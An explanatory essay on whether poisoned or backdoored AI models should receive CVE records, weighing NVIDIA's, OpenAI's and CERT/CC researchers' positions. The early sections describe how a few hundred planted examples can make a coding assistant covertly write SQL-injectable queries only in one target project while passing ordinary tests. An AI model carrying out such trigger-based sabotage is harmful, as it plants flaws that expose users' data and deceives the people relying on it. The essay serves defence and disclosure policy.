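# Poisoned AI Models as Vulnerabilities: When a Backdoored Model Merits a CVE Record, and Why Poisoning Is Hard to Tell from Poor Training

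## What a poisoned model is and what a CVE record does

A poisoned AI model is one whose behaviour someone has deliberately corrupted, either by tampering with the examples it learns from or by training it further on harmful ones. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue that gives each known security flaw in a product its own identifier, so that users can find and remove the flaw. Companies install AI models much as they install other software, as files with a name and a version number, so a security team might reasonably expect to look up a bad one in the catalogue. But the defect in a poisoned model lies in numbers produced by training rather than in faulty code, and specialists disagree over whether the catalogue should include such defects.

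### A coding assistant that fails in one project

A company might download a language model and connect it to its programmers' editors as a coding assistant for routine code. The assistant writes secure database queries in almost every project, but in files that belong to one target project, it writes queries that an outsider can exploit. The programmers on that project notice nothing odd because the queries return the right results for every honest user.

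The flaw is SQL injection. Programs commonly send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds those commands by pasting in whatever a user types. An attacker can then type SQL into a field meant for a name, and the database runs it as a command, which may expose or delete other people's records.

```
# Injectable: the typed text becomes part of the command
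db.execute("SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the typed text travels separately, as plain data
db.execute("SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines look up the account of a customer named Smith. Programmers were writing the injectable form long before language models existed, so one such query in a file isn't evidence of an attacker.

The injectable query is called the payload, the harmful output that the attacker wants. The trigger is the cue that makes the model produce it. A trigger can be a property of the input, as it is for this assistant, which writes the injectable query when the file belongs to the target project. A model can recognise such a file from folder names, module names and house style. A trigger can also be a fixed string, such as a rare word in a prompt. A backdoor is the planted behaviour that produces the payload when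 the trigger is present and stays dormant otherwise.

### How a few examples plant a backdoor

A code model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model existing code, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual fragment more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model learns to write the safe form of a query because that form usually followed similar code in the training examples, not because anyone entered a rule requiring it. Developers often fine-tune the model afterwards by repeating the procedure on a smaller, more selective set of examples.

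Data poisoning exploits the fact that this procedure has no notion of an honest example. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write D for the clean examples and D_p for the planted ones. The developer, unaware of the difference, trains on both together and looks for weights θ that make the total loss small:

total loss = Σ ℓ(x, θ) over x in D + Σ ℓ(x, θ) over x in D_p

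The loss ℓ for an example is high when the model gives a low probability to the code that comes next in it. Planted and clean examples count equally in the sum.

A hypothetical example shows why a small D_p can be enough. Suppose the training set holds 100,000 database queries, all of them safe, of which 50 come from the target project. The attacker adds 200 injectable queries in files that look like the target project's. The planted queries make up about 0.2 per cent of the whole set, far too few to change how the model writes queries in general, but 80 per cent of the queries in files that look like the target project's. A model that can distinguish the two contexts reaches a lower total loss by writing the injectable form in files like these and the safe form elsewhere. In real training, the safe habit the model learns elsewhere carries over into the target project and makes the attack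 harder, and only experiments can establish how many planted examples it takes to overcome that habit.

Not all poisoning involves a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate attacks, which raise a model's overall error rate, from targeted attacks, which make it fail on specific inputs that the attacker chooses but does not alter. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants, and the model learns to connect them. The survey cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from its users and picked up offensive statements from them, as a case of poisoning outside the laboratory. Unlike Tay, which failed publicly, a backdoored model works for nearly everyone who uses it.

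Most of the research in the survey concerns image classifiers, and the coding assistant does not fit the survey's categories perfectly. In the usual image attack, someone has to add the trigger to the picture when the model is used. With the coding assistant, the target project's programmers supply the trigger themselves by opening their own files, which is closer to a targeted attack. The attacker therefore needs no access to their machines while the assistant is working and can wait for the vulnerable software to appear.

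Ordinary tests miss this for two reasons. First, developers usually judge a coding assistant by giving it programming problems and running the code it produces, and an injectable query passes if the test checks only that it returns the right rows. Second, the trigger is very likely to be missing from the test prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the marks of the target project, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If one does appear, the tester sees a single insecure query among the ordinary mistakes that any assistant makes. OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, keeps a list of risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* says that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger arrives, which makes the change hard to test for.

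### Poisoning and its neighbours

Four different attacks tend to end up under the heading of "malicious models", and they call for different remedies.

An attacker who poisons training data publishes files where a developer is likely to collect them. The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model, which the attacker never touches. According to Cinà and colleagues, organisations are exposed to this attack because gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many take it from outside sources they cannot vouch for.

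Malicious fine-tuning is more direct than data poisoning. The attacker takes a sound model, trains it further on examples that tie a trigger to a payload, and offers the altered weights for download. The survey also describes a related case, outsourced training, where a customer without enough computing power has a third party do all the training. The customer can still check the finished model's accuracy on held-out examples, but a competently backdoored model will pass. Poisoned data and malicious fine-tuning can leave very similar backdoors in the weights, but they differ in who is to blame. When the data was poisoned, the model's supplier is also a victim, whereas in malicious fine-tuning the supplier may be the attacker.

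Malicious code in a model file is an older problem. Some file formats, such as Python's "pickle", can hold instructions that the computer runs as it loads the file. OWASP lists this as malware, a risk in addition to data poisoning. The model itself may have no flaws, since the code does its damage before the model produces any output. A scanner can search the file for such instructions, and converting the file to a format that stores only numbers removes them. A backdoor survives that conversion because it is contained in the numbers.

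In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that the model reads at run time, such as a comment in a source file, and the model follows it. The weights don't change, and the bad behaviour stops when the text is removed. This can resemble a backdoor, since in both cases something in the file leads the model to write bad code. But an injected prompt contains the instruction, while a backdoor's trigger may be a harmless detail such as a project's name, which has no special effect on a model without the backdoor. OWASP's page on poisoning blurs this distinction a little by including prompt injection among its example attacks.

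Poisoned training data and malicious fine-tuning are the hard cases for the CVE list because they leave the defect only in the model's weights.

### Who runs the CVE list

The CVE programme dates from 1999. Each CVE record describes one vulnerability and has an identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number, such as CVE-2020-29380. According to the CVE Program's description of its structure, a Board oversees the programme, and the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, serves as its secretariat and maintains its infrastructure. The Top-Level Roots are under the Board, and each is responsible for its own hierarchy. For years the only two were MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, joined them in December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*.

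CISA pays MITRE to run the CVE program, and in April 2025 the money nearly ran out. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that the agency granted an eleven-month extension and later promised to go on paying, under a contract whose terms even the Board has not seen. The workload is also growing. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026, and IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. Any proposal for a new kind of entry would go to a program that already struggles with its existing workload.

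CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) write most of these records, rather than MITRE or CISA. CNAs are organisations with permission to assign identifiers and publish records within a stated scope. CISA (2025) counted more than 460 of them. Many are suppliers that cover their own products; others are research groups, national response teams or companies that pay outsiders for bug reports. Scality (2026), a storage supplier that had recently become a CNA, wrote that it checks a report, assigns an identifier, and publishes the affected versions and the remedy when the fix is ready.

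The supplier usually gets the first chance to decide whether to assign a CVE identifier. If a vulnerability is already public and the CNA with the best claim to it declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root takes over the decision and can direct another CNA to assign the identifier. This "right of first refusal" works well when suppliers want their products fixed, but it is less suited to a model whose supplier planted the flaw.

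### What counts as a vulnerability

*CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CVE Program's governing text, defines a vulnerability in two parts, joined by a semicolon with neither "and" nor "or". Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The first part defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, an attacker might read or alter data without permission, or take down a service. The second part is more loosely worded and covers "conditions or behaviors" that make it possible to violate a security policy, even an implicit one.

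OWASP calls data poisoning an integrity attack because it makes a model's predictions less accurate. In vulnerability work, a loss of integrity more often means that someone has altered data or systems without permission. A backdoored coding assistant clearly fits the first meaning, but whether it fits the second depends on what happens to the code it writes.

Several more specific rules are relevant to poisoned models. In these rules, capitalised MUST means an obligation, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option.

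- Behaviour with no security impact SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability.
- General-purpose malicious code MUST NOT count as one. A computer virus is a weapon, and the list is a catalogue of flaws in other things.
- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious MAY count. The rule gives trojan horses, backdoors and supply chain compromises as examples.
- A CNA MUST NOT decide for or against an identifier solely on the type of technology, and the examples of technology include artificial intelligence and machine learning.

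A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, which is well short of proof. If the CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, the CVE Program recommends that it assign the identifier so that people debating the issue have a common name for it.

### What a record contains and how a team uses it

A record must name at least one affected or possibly affected product, using details such as the supplier and version. It must also have a description in English, a link to public information about the flaw, and a statement of the flaw's type or cause. Since version 4.2.0, a CNA that cannot yet determine the type or cause may publish the record without it and add it later. The record should list any versions that contain a fix.

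The rules recommend identifying the type of flaw with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of weakness that lead to vulnerabilities, in which SQL injection is number 89. Severity is usually a score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) from facts such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. We Speak CVE, the programme's podcast, mentions CVSS scores among the data a CNA can add to a record.

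Suppose the coding assistant had a record that listed version 2.1 as affected and version 2.2 as fixed. A company's scanner compares the software on its machines with the published records and finds version 2.1 on forty machines. The scanner opens a ticket, and the severity score helps the company decide how soon to deal with it. An engineer installs version 2.2 and runs the scan again to check that no old copies remain. No one at the company has to understand backdoors for this to work, but the scanner has to be able to identify the product. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP working group on product identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier. Models seem likely to make this problem worse, because users rename them, compress them and fine-tune them further.

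Installing version 2.2 does not fix the queries that version 2.1 has already written. They remain in the target project's code until somebody finds them. If the project has released that code, each injectable query is an ordinary vulnerability in the project and can have its own CVE record without any argument about AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record members' observation that knowing the fix may not be enough when a flaw also calls for investigation. The team with the forty machines would need to know which project the attacker targeted and when the bad version arrived.

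## The case for keeping CVE records to the software around the model

A CVE record for version 2.1 of the coding assistant would name the model as the vulnerable product. Some specialists think a model is nearly always the wrong product to name. NVIDIA's September 2025 post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes this case in detail. The CVE Program's AI Working Group also holds that most AI security issues arise in applications.

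NVIDIA bases its argument on the fact that a file of weights does nothing until a program loads it. The program controls who may send prompts, separates users' sessions, and passes output to other software. Attackers get in through these functions, which developers can patch. A CVE record that names the program therefore leads to a fix that security teams can install, while one that names the weights may not.

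### Where NVIDIA places the flaw

NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVE records for models into three categories, and only the first would normally get records. Application and framework flaws are mistakes in the software that serves the model, such as careless session handling. (A framework is a library, such as TensorFlow, that loads and runs models.) Supply chain issues include tampered weights, poisoned datasets and compromised download sites, and NVIDIA would track them with supply chain security tools. Statistical behaviours, such as bias or a tendency to memorise training data, come with machine learning in general, and NVIDIA expects application designers to allow for them.

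To explain why, NVIDIA compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which the attacker infers data from how a web page responds. Suppose a page shows only "found" or "not found". An attacker can add a condition to the database query that tests whether a customer's balance is above 511, then halve the remaining range with each further query. Ten queries are enough to find any whole-number balance from 0 to 1,023. The database processes all ten correctly. The flaw is in the application that passed untrusted input to the database, so the CVE record is for the application.

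The CVE Program's rules support this reasoning. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions. If there is no secure way, one identifier covers them all. For example, databases can accept user input as plain data, so an injection flaw belongs to the application that failed to use that option.

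NVIDIA then puts two questions to any proposed record for a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

For almost every known attack, NVIDIA answers no to both.

### How common attacks fare

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights or train a copy. The attack is easier if the service returns logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next word. NVIDIA blames the service for allowing unlimited queries and returning too much detail, since the model itself is working as intended. Other companies treat extraction as a security problem. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as critical in its severity guide for AI systems. Google (2023) excluded extraction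 from its criteria for rewarding bug reports when the copy was imprecise or the model was not confidential. Both positions are largely compatible with NVIDIA's, because a CVE record could name the service that exposed the model.

Data leakage is harder to fit into the argument. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set, or get the model to reproduce the record. NVIDIA again regards this as normal behaviour that the surrounding system should control, by monitoring queries or applying differential privacy. But developers usually apply differential privacy during training, adding noise so that no single record has much influence on the weights, and that changes the model rather than the application. And if anyone can download the weights, an attacker can query the model on a private machine, where no application monitors the queries. NVIDIA's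 summary of the CVE definition also leaves out the looser second part, which covers violations of a security policy and might well include a model that reproduces confidential records.

NVIDIA has a stronger case with adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. For example, changes too small to notice can make a model read a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions, are similar. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its reward programme: they usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same, and a model may have an infinite number. A catalogue that gives each distinct flaw its own number would have the same problems. The CVE rules also advise against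 counting a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

When a model file contains malicious code, NVIDIA assigns any CVE record to the framework or file format that allowed the code to run, because switching to a safer one removes the danger. It mentions pickle files and "lambda layers", which are pieces of custom code stored inside a model that run when the model computes its output.

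NVIDIA's broader worry is that CVE records about models would add noise. A record saying that a model can be jailbroken would apply to every other model too, and no new version would fix the problem. Security teams have little time for such records. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July on using AI to find vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered, participants described a sharp rise in workload, duplicate reports, false positives, and trouble matching records to affected products. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued there that a growing list is no catastrophe, because the programme exists to name vulnerabilities. But a name is useful only if it identifies a specific vulnerability.

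### The exception for backdoored weights

NVIDIA concedes one exception. When an attacker deliberately poisons the training data and leaves a reproducible backdoor in a particular file of weights, the result is "a discrete, trackable artifact" and may deserve a CVE record. A backdoor is reproducible if anyone who has the file and knows the trigger can set off the payload again.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. NVIDIA lists poisoned datasets among the supply chain issues that do not need CVE records, and it includes poisoning among the attacks that any model is open to. The mere possibility of poisoning does not merit a record, since every model can be poisoned, just as every program can contain a bug. But a record for version 2.1 would document that somebody had actually poisoned this model.

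The coding assistant shows how a backdoored model can pass both of NVIDIA's questions. Its intended function is to write working code without planting holes in it, and in the target project it writes queries that let outsiders read or alter other people's data. One might object that the model only applies its weights as trained, which is how NVIDIA excuses a model that misreads a stop sign. But that is true of every backdoored model, so taken literally it would rule out NVIDIA's own exception. "Intended" has to refer to what the supplier meant the model to do, and the supplier did not mean it to sabotage one customer. (If the supplier planted the backdoor, the function it advertised to customers is the better standard.)

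A more serious objection is that the model harms nobody until a programmer accepts the query and releases the code. The company could review or scan every suggestion, and one could argue that this is a secure way to use the assistant, which would shift the blame back to the application. Review is sensible with any coding assistant, but here it would have to catch flaws that someone planted on purpose in the one project where the programmers have no reason to expect them. If someone tampered with a database so that it returned every customer's record whenever a query contained a certain word, few people would blame the applications that relied on it. The assistant is closer to that database than to the one in NVIDIA's comparison.

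The question about the identifier is easier. Version 2.1 has the backdoor and version 2.2 does not, so the company could use a record to identify which machines to update. If there were no version 2.2, the company could still remove the model, and the CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. This assumes someone has shown that version 2.1 differs from other assistants. If it writes insecure queries about as often as its competitors do, NVIDIA's objection to restating a general weakness fully applies.

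NVIDIA still prefers supply chain controls in many of these cases, particularly checks on provenance and authenticity. These controls have a major advantage, since they can work before anyone installs the model. A supplier can publish a digital signature for its weights, and a customer's computer can refuse any file that fails the check. The customer can then detect a file that an attacker has replaced on a download site, without anyone having to find the trigger.

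Signatures do much less against poisoned training data. The supplier unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model and then signs it, so the customer's signature check succeeds. A malicious supplier can also sign its own backdoored model. Records of where the training data came from would help more, because once someone identified the poisoned files, the supplier could work out which models were trained on them. But customers who had already installed those models would still need to be warned, and a CVE record is one way to do that. Supply chain controls and CVE records serve different purposes, and NVIDIA gives no reason why a company should have to choose between them.

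### OpenAI's policy for its own products

NVIDIA was commenting on the CVE list as a whole, whereas OpenAI (2025) had to write its own rules because it is the CNA for its own products. The *OpenAI CVE assignment policy*, dated 20 November 2025, covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes. It applies to flaws that people find outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

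OpenAI excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", a category that includes a model's behaviour and content. It gives jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as examples, and asks people to report them through separate channels. Of the remaining flaws, it assigns identifiers only to those that are exploitable and important. It assigns none to misconfigurations, informational findings or "defense-in-depth" fixes, which strengthen a backup layer of protection. It also generally assigns none to server-side issues, meaning flaws on OpenAI's own machines.

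The policy does not mention poisoned training data, backdoors or weights. On a broad reading, the exclusion covers insecure code written by a model, because a model's output is part of its behaviour. On a narrower reading, an outsider who corrupts a model's training has compromised the integrity of OpenAI's systems or data, which is a technical vulnerability. The examples slightly support the narrower reading, because none involves anyone tampering with the model. Even on that reading, a backdoor reported in a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers would probably get no identifier, because of the rule on server-side issues. For a model that customers download, the answer would also depend on whether weights count as "software we distribute".

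OpenAI's decision would not necessarily be final. If a vulnerability is public and a CNA has documented in advance that it won't assign an identifier, the CNA counts as having declined, and the decision passes to a Root. If the backdoor isn't yet public and OpenAI decides that it is not a vulnerability, the person who reported it has to go through the programme's dispute process.

### What other developers have published

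Few AI developers have addressed the question this directly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI-related risks. It classed 46 companies as proactive about AI vulnerabilities, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Companies generally included model extraction in scope, but many excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. These policies mostly govern who may report a problem and who gets paid, and a company can reward a report without publishing a CVE record.

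As early as 2019, a Microsoft guide that helps staff sort reports of AI security problems listed both data poisoning and attacks on shared collections of models (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). In one example, a company trains a model on data from a trusted website after an attacker has broken into the site and altered the data. The guide does not promise a CVE record for such problems.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. A separate policy generally covers reports from outside researchers to Anthropic, so the disclosure policy for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities is not a counterpart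 to OpenAI's.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

OpenAI's rule on server-side issues reflects an older view of what the CVE list was for. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an early rule that limited the list to products customers controlled or could install. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a 2019 change admitted cloud vulnerabilities that customers or peers had to act to resolve. The current rules are broader still, recommending a public record if a vulnerability could cause significant harm or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk.

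Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) shows why that "or" matters. Microsoft announced that it would issue identifiers for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers didn't need to do anything, and SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud made the same commitment. Such records carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to show customers that the product exists only on the supplier's servers. Hosted AI products already have records of this kind. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows one for Microsoft's office assistant, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The recorded flaw is a failure to check input properly, which is an ordinary application flaw, and NVIDIA would also place it in the application.

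A CVE record is fairly easy to justify for downloadable weights, because the supplier can withdraw a version from its website but can't remove the copies customers already have. Customers have to find and replace those copies themselves, and a record with a version number helps them do that. One exception is a model that a company fine-tunes for its own staff and never releases, since the CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available.

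A supplier that hosts the model can replace the weights on its own servers, which gives every customer the fix at once. For many flaws, customers then have nothing left to do, which is a reasonable argument for not giving server-side issues CVE records. The argument is weak for a coding assistant, because customers still have to search their own code for the injectable queries. Even under the narrower 2019 rule, there would have been a case for a record.

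A record for a hosted assistant would look somewhat different, because the customer has no file to scan for and the supplier may have changed the weights several times under the same product name. The CVE rules allow products to be identified by dates as well as versions, so the record could state that the assistant was affected between, say, 3 March and 20 April. A company could then review the code its programmers had accepted from the assistant in those seven weeks, if it had kept track of that code.

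## The case for giving a backdoored model its own record

Some vulnerability specialists were considering CVE records for models five years before NVIDIA made its exception for backdoored weights. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and two colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. All four worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports and is a CNA.

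The paper explains that the US National Vulnerability Database requires a CVE identifier for every entry. Federal security rules tell agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean the ones in the database. Commercial scanners also rely on CVE records, so a flaw without an identifier can be public and well understood while no security team has it on its list of work.

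### Why a trained model can count as a product

An identifier could go either to the algorithm that trains models or to one trained model. CERT/CC had already published a note about gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training. According to the note, an attacker can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs at will. Spring and colleagues worked through the CNA rules of the time and concluded that the flaw seemed to qualify for a CVE identifier. Several of them and several CERT/CC analysts were still reluctant to assign one. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier can fix it, and they thought the flaw belonged in CWE, the catalogue of general weaknesses.

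A trained model is a much easier case. Spring and colleagues call it "fairly clearly a product" because it is a component of a software system, has a defined version, and can stay in use for years. One model they discuss had been available for download since 2016. A model that exists only for an afternoon during development would not need a record.

Spring and colleagues also require that the model can enter a vulnerable state, which depends on its surroundings as well as its weights. Stickers on stop signs were no threat to machine learning until people put it into self-driving cars. Similarly, the weights of the coding assistant from the earlier sections do no harm on a disk or in a project that the attacker doesn't care about, but become dangerous when somebody uses them in the target project. NVIDIA blames the application because weights do nothing by themselves, whereas Spring and colleagues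 consider this dependence on context normal for vulnerabilities.

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides on the same work, lists things that do not get CVE identifiers, including individual instances of a vulnerability and whole categories. In the coding assistant's case, the copies on the company's forty machines are instances and "backdoored models" is a category. Of the three, only version 2.1 could have a record, because it is the product.

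### What "CVE-tee" would change

Spring and colleagues invented a record, "CVE-tee", to see how a model's record would work in practice. It is based on a T-shirt pattern, designed by Xu and colleagues, that stopped two popular image models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Both models were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. The record would name particular downloadable versions of the two models as affected.

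The T-shirt in CVE-tee exploits a weakness that the models acquired in normal training, not a backdoor that someone planted. NVIDIA would therefore object to CVE-tee for the same reasons it objects to a record for a misread stop sign. But the paper covers all six stages of handling a vulnerability, and several of the difficulties it describes are smaller for a backdoored model.

Discovery would hardly change, although many more people would count as vulnerability researchers, since academics had published over 1,900 papers on attacking and defending models since 2014. A bigger concern was that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have an open CVE record. Spring and colleagues thought this might be useful as a warning, but it would make the records nearly useless for telling a bad model from a good one. A record for the backdoor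 in version 2.1 would help tell models apart, because most presumably don't contain that backdoor. The backdoor is harder to find, however, because someone investigating the assistant has to find a trigger that somebody else chose, whereas the T-shirt researchers could choose a model and search for a pattern that fooled it.

Intake, where staff sort and rank incoming reports, is difficult because a model can have many copies. Faster R-CNN first appeared in one programming language. Its developers then released a version in another, and other people rebuilt it in several machine learning frameworks. Keeping track of all these models and their descendants is, in the paper's words, "a non-trivial task". It would be just as hard for the coding assistant if other developers had fine-tuned version 2.1 and released the results under new names.

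Analysis means finding the root cause and working out what to do about it. Spring and colleagues saw an advantage in naming a model at this stage. A record about gradient descent could include only general advice, while CVE-tee could include specific measures, such as requiring uniforms or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt, though neither measure repairs the model. Advice about the assistant would be simpler, since the company can stop using version 2.1.

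Coordination brings together the people who need to know about a flaw before it becomes public. Spring and colleagues point out that there is no list of which suppliers use which models, and a CVE record would not create one. They also warn that researchers might share fewer models if they saw a record as a mark against their work. That could happen with backdoors too, particularly where the developer was itself a victim of poisoned data. But software suppliers face the same embarrassment when they publish records about their own products, and many do so routinely. Spring and colleagues mention medical devices as a field where manufacturers and security teams slowly built the necessary trust.

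Disclosure may be harder for a backdoor. Machine learning researchers usually publish an attack without warning anyone, while security researchers generally give the supplier time to prepare a fix. Publishing CVE-tee early gives people a T-shirt pattern, but publishing the coding assistant's backdoor early could tell outsiders which project to search for injectable queries. That project's programmers need the same information to find and repair the queries, so whoever discovers the backdoor should tell them privately first. The public record could then name version 2.1 and describe the type of payload, but leave out the trigger until the project has released its repairs.

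The last stage is response, when a company finds its affected systems and fixes them. Spring and colleagues expected finding the systems to be difficult, because companies often don't list models among their assets. Fixing CVE-tee would also be difficult, because nobody knew how to make the models robust. The record might stay open indefinitely, even though many organisations have policies that require them to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly. They count retiring a vulnerable system as a fix. Few companies would retire an image model because a T-shirt can fool it, but it would be reasonable to retire a model that sabotages its user's code.

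The paper makes no strong recommendation for or against such records. It does say that the CNA rules would not need to change, and that closer contact between machine learning researchers and security teams would benefit both. It is therefore better evidence that records for models are feasible than that they are a good idea. The argument for giving a backdoored model its own record has to rest mostly on the differences between a backdoor and CVE-tee.

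### CISA's suggestion and the objection about noise

Spring returned to the subject in 2023 in an article he wrote with Christine Lai for CISA, the agency that funds the CVE programme. According to StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, the article told AI engineers to use something like the existing CVE system for vulnerabilities in models. This summary doesn't make clear whether CISA wanted those vulnerabilities on the CVE list itself or in a similar but separate system.

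StackAware called it "a pretty bad recommendation" because CVE records already create a lot of noise and AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

Spring and colleagues estimated that records for models would number no more than several hundred a year. Five hundred would have been 2.5 per cent of the roughly 20,000 records in 2019, and would be about 1 per cent of the 48,171 that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives for 2025. The estimate dates from before the boom in language models, so it may well be too low for flaws like CVE-tee. If only backdoored models qualified, though, the number of records would depend on how many backdoors people had found in public models, which is likely to be far smaller than the number of models that people can fool.

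Even a single record can add noise if a security team spends an hour on it and finds nothing to act on. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. To decide that, teams need to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach it. A company that has never installed the coding assistant can dismiss its record at once if the record identifies the product in a form that a scanner can match.

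The objection about non-determinism is stronger. A language model normally picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the coding assistant might write an injectable query for one tester and a safe query for the next. The second tester could reasonably report that the backdoor does not exist. Ordinary software also has intermittent flaws, such as bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and investigators deal with them by running the program many times.

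The same approach works for a model if the effect is large. Suppose the assistant writes injectable queries 2 per cent of the time in most projects and 70 per cent of the time in the target project. A tester who requests 100 queries in each setting should see about 2 injectable ones in the first and about 70 in the second. Anyone who repeats the test will find a similar gap, even though individual answers are not reproducible. Testers can also set most models to choose the most likely next token every time, which removes most of the variation.

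Spring and colleagues had already suggested fitting such rates into the CVE rules by treating a product's acceptable error rate as its security policy. An attacker who pushes the model beyond that rate has then violated the policy. They admitted that security analysts may find such a policy difficult to reason about. Somebody must also decide what rate is acceptable, and few suppliers of coding assistants promise a maximum number of injectable queries. StackAware's objection remains strong for backdoors with small effects. If the trigger raised the rate from 2 per cent to 4, testers would need far more than 100 queries to agree that anything was wrong.

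### Precedents in ordinary software

The CVE list already includes records for legitimate products that attackers corrupted. CVE-2023-29059 covers the desktop app of 3CX, a supplier of business phone systems, and CVE-2024-3094 covers xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems use. In both cases, attackers got malicious code into official releases, so people who downloaded the software from the proper place also installed the malicious code.

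Both records are older than the rule that would now cover them. Under version 3.0 of the CNA rules, which Spring and colleagues quote, CNAs mostly decided at their own discretion what counted as a vulnerability. Under version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024, a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious MAY count. This explicitly permitted what CNAs were already doing.

The same rules forbid identifiers for general-purpose malicious code, such as computer viruses. People don't install viruses for useful features, so they don't need to know which version is safe. People did want xz Utils, and they needed to know which releases to remove. A company that relies on the coding assistant needs the same information about the model, which supports giving backdoored models identifiers.

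The CVE list isn't limited to mistakes in code. CVE-2004-2761 concerns MD5, a mathematical procedure that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint, however carefully a programmer writes the software that computes it. The flaw in xz Utils was code, while the flaw in the assistant is a pattern in billions of numbers. But if a CVE record can cover a flaw in a published procedure, it is hard to see why one could never cover a flaw in a published file of weights.

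Suppliers can also settle some cases themselves, because under the rules CNAs SHOULD agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) lists "model poisoning" and "data poisoning" as vulnerability types, in a category for flaws that an attacker could exploit to manipulate a model during training. That wording may refer to the flaw in the training process that let the attacker in, rather than to the resulting model. Still, if Microsoft announced that one of its released models was itself vulnerable because of poisoning, another CNA would need a good reason to disagree.

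### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The rule on corrupted products refers to products "modified to become malicious". Malicious fine-tuning fits this description well, because someone has altered a sound model. Poisoned training data fits less well, because if the attacker planted the examples before training began, there was never a sound model to modify. The rule also extends to "similar supply chain compromises", though, and a CNA could reasonably count training data as part of a model's supply chain. A model that its own supplier designed with a backdoor is further from the wording, because nobody modified it or compromised its supply chain. The broader definition of a vulnerability, which refers to violating a security policy, would probably be a better basis for that record.

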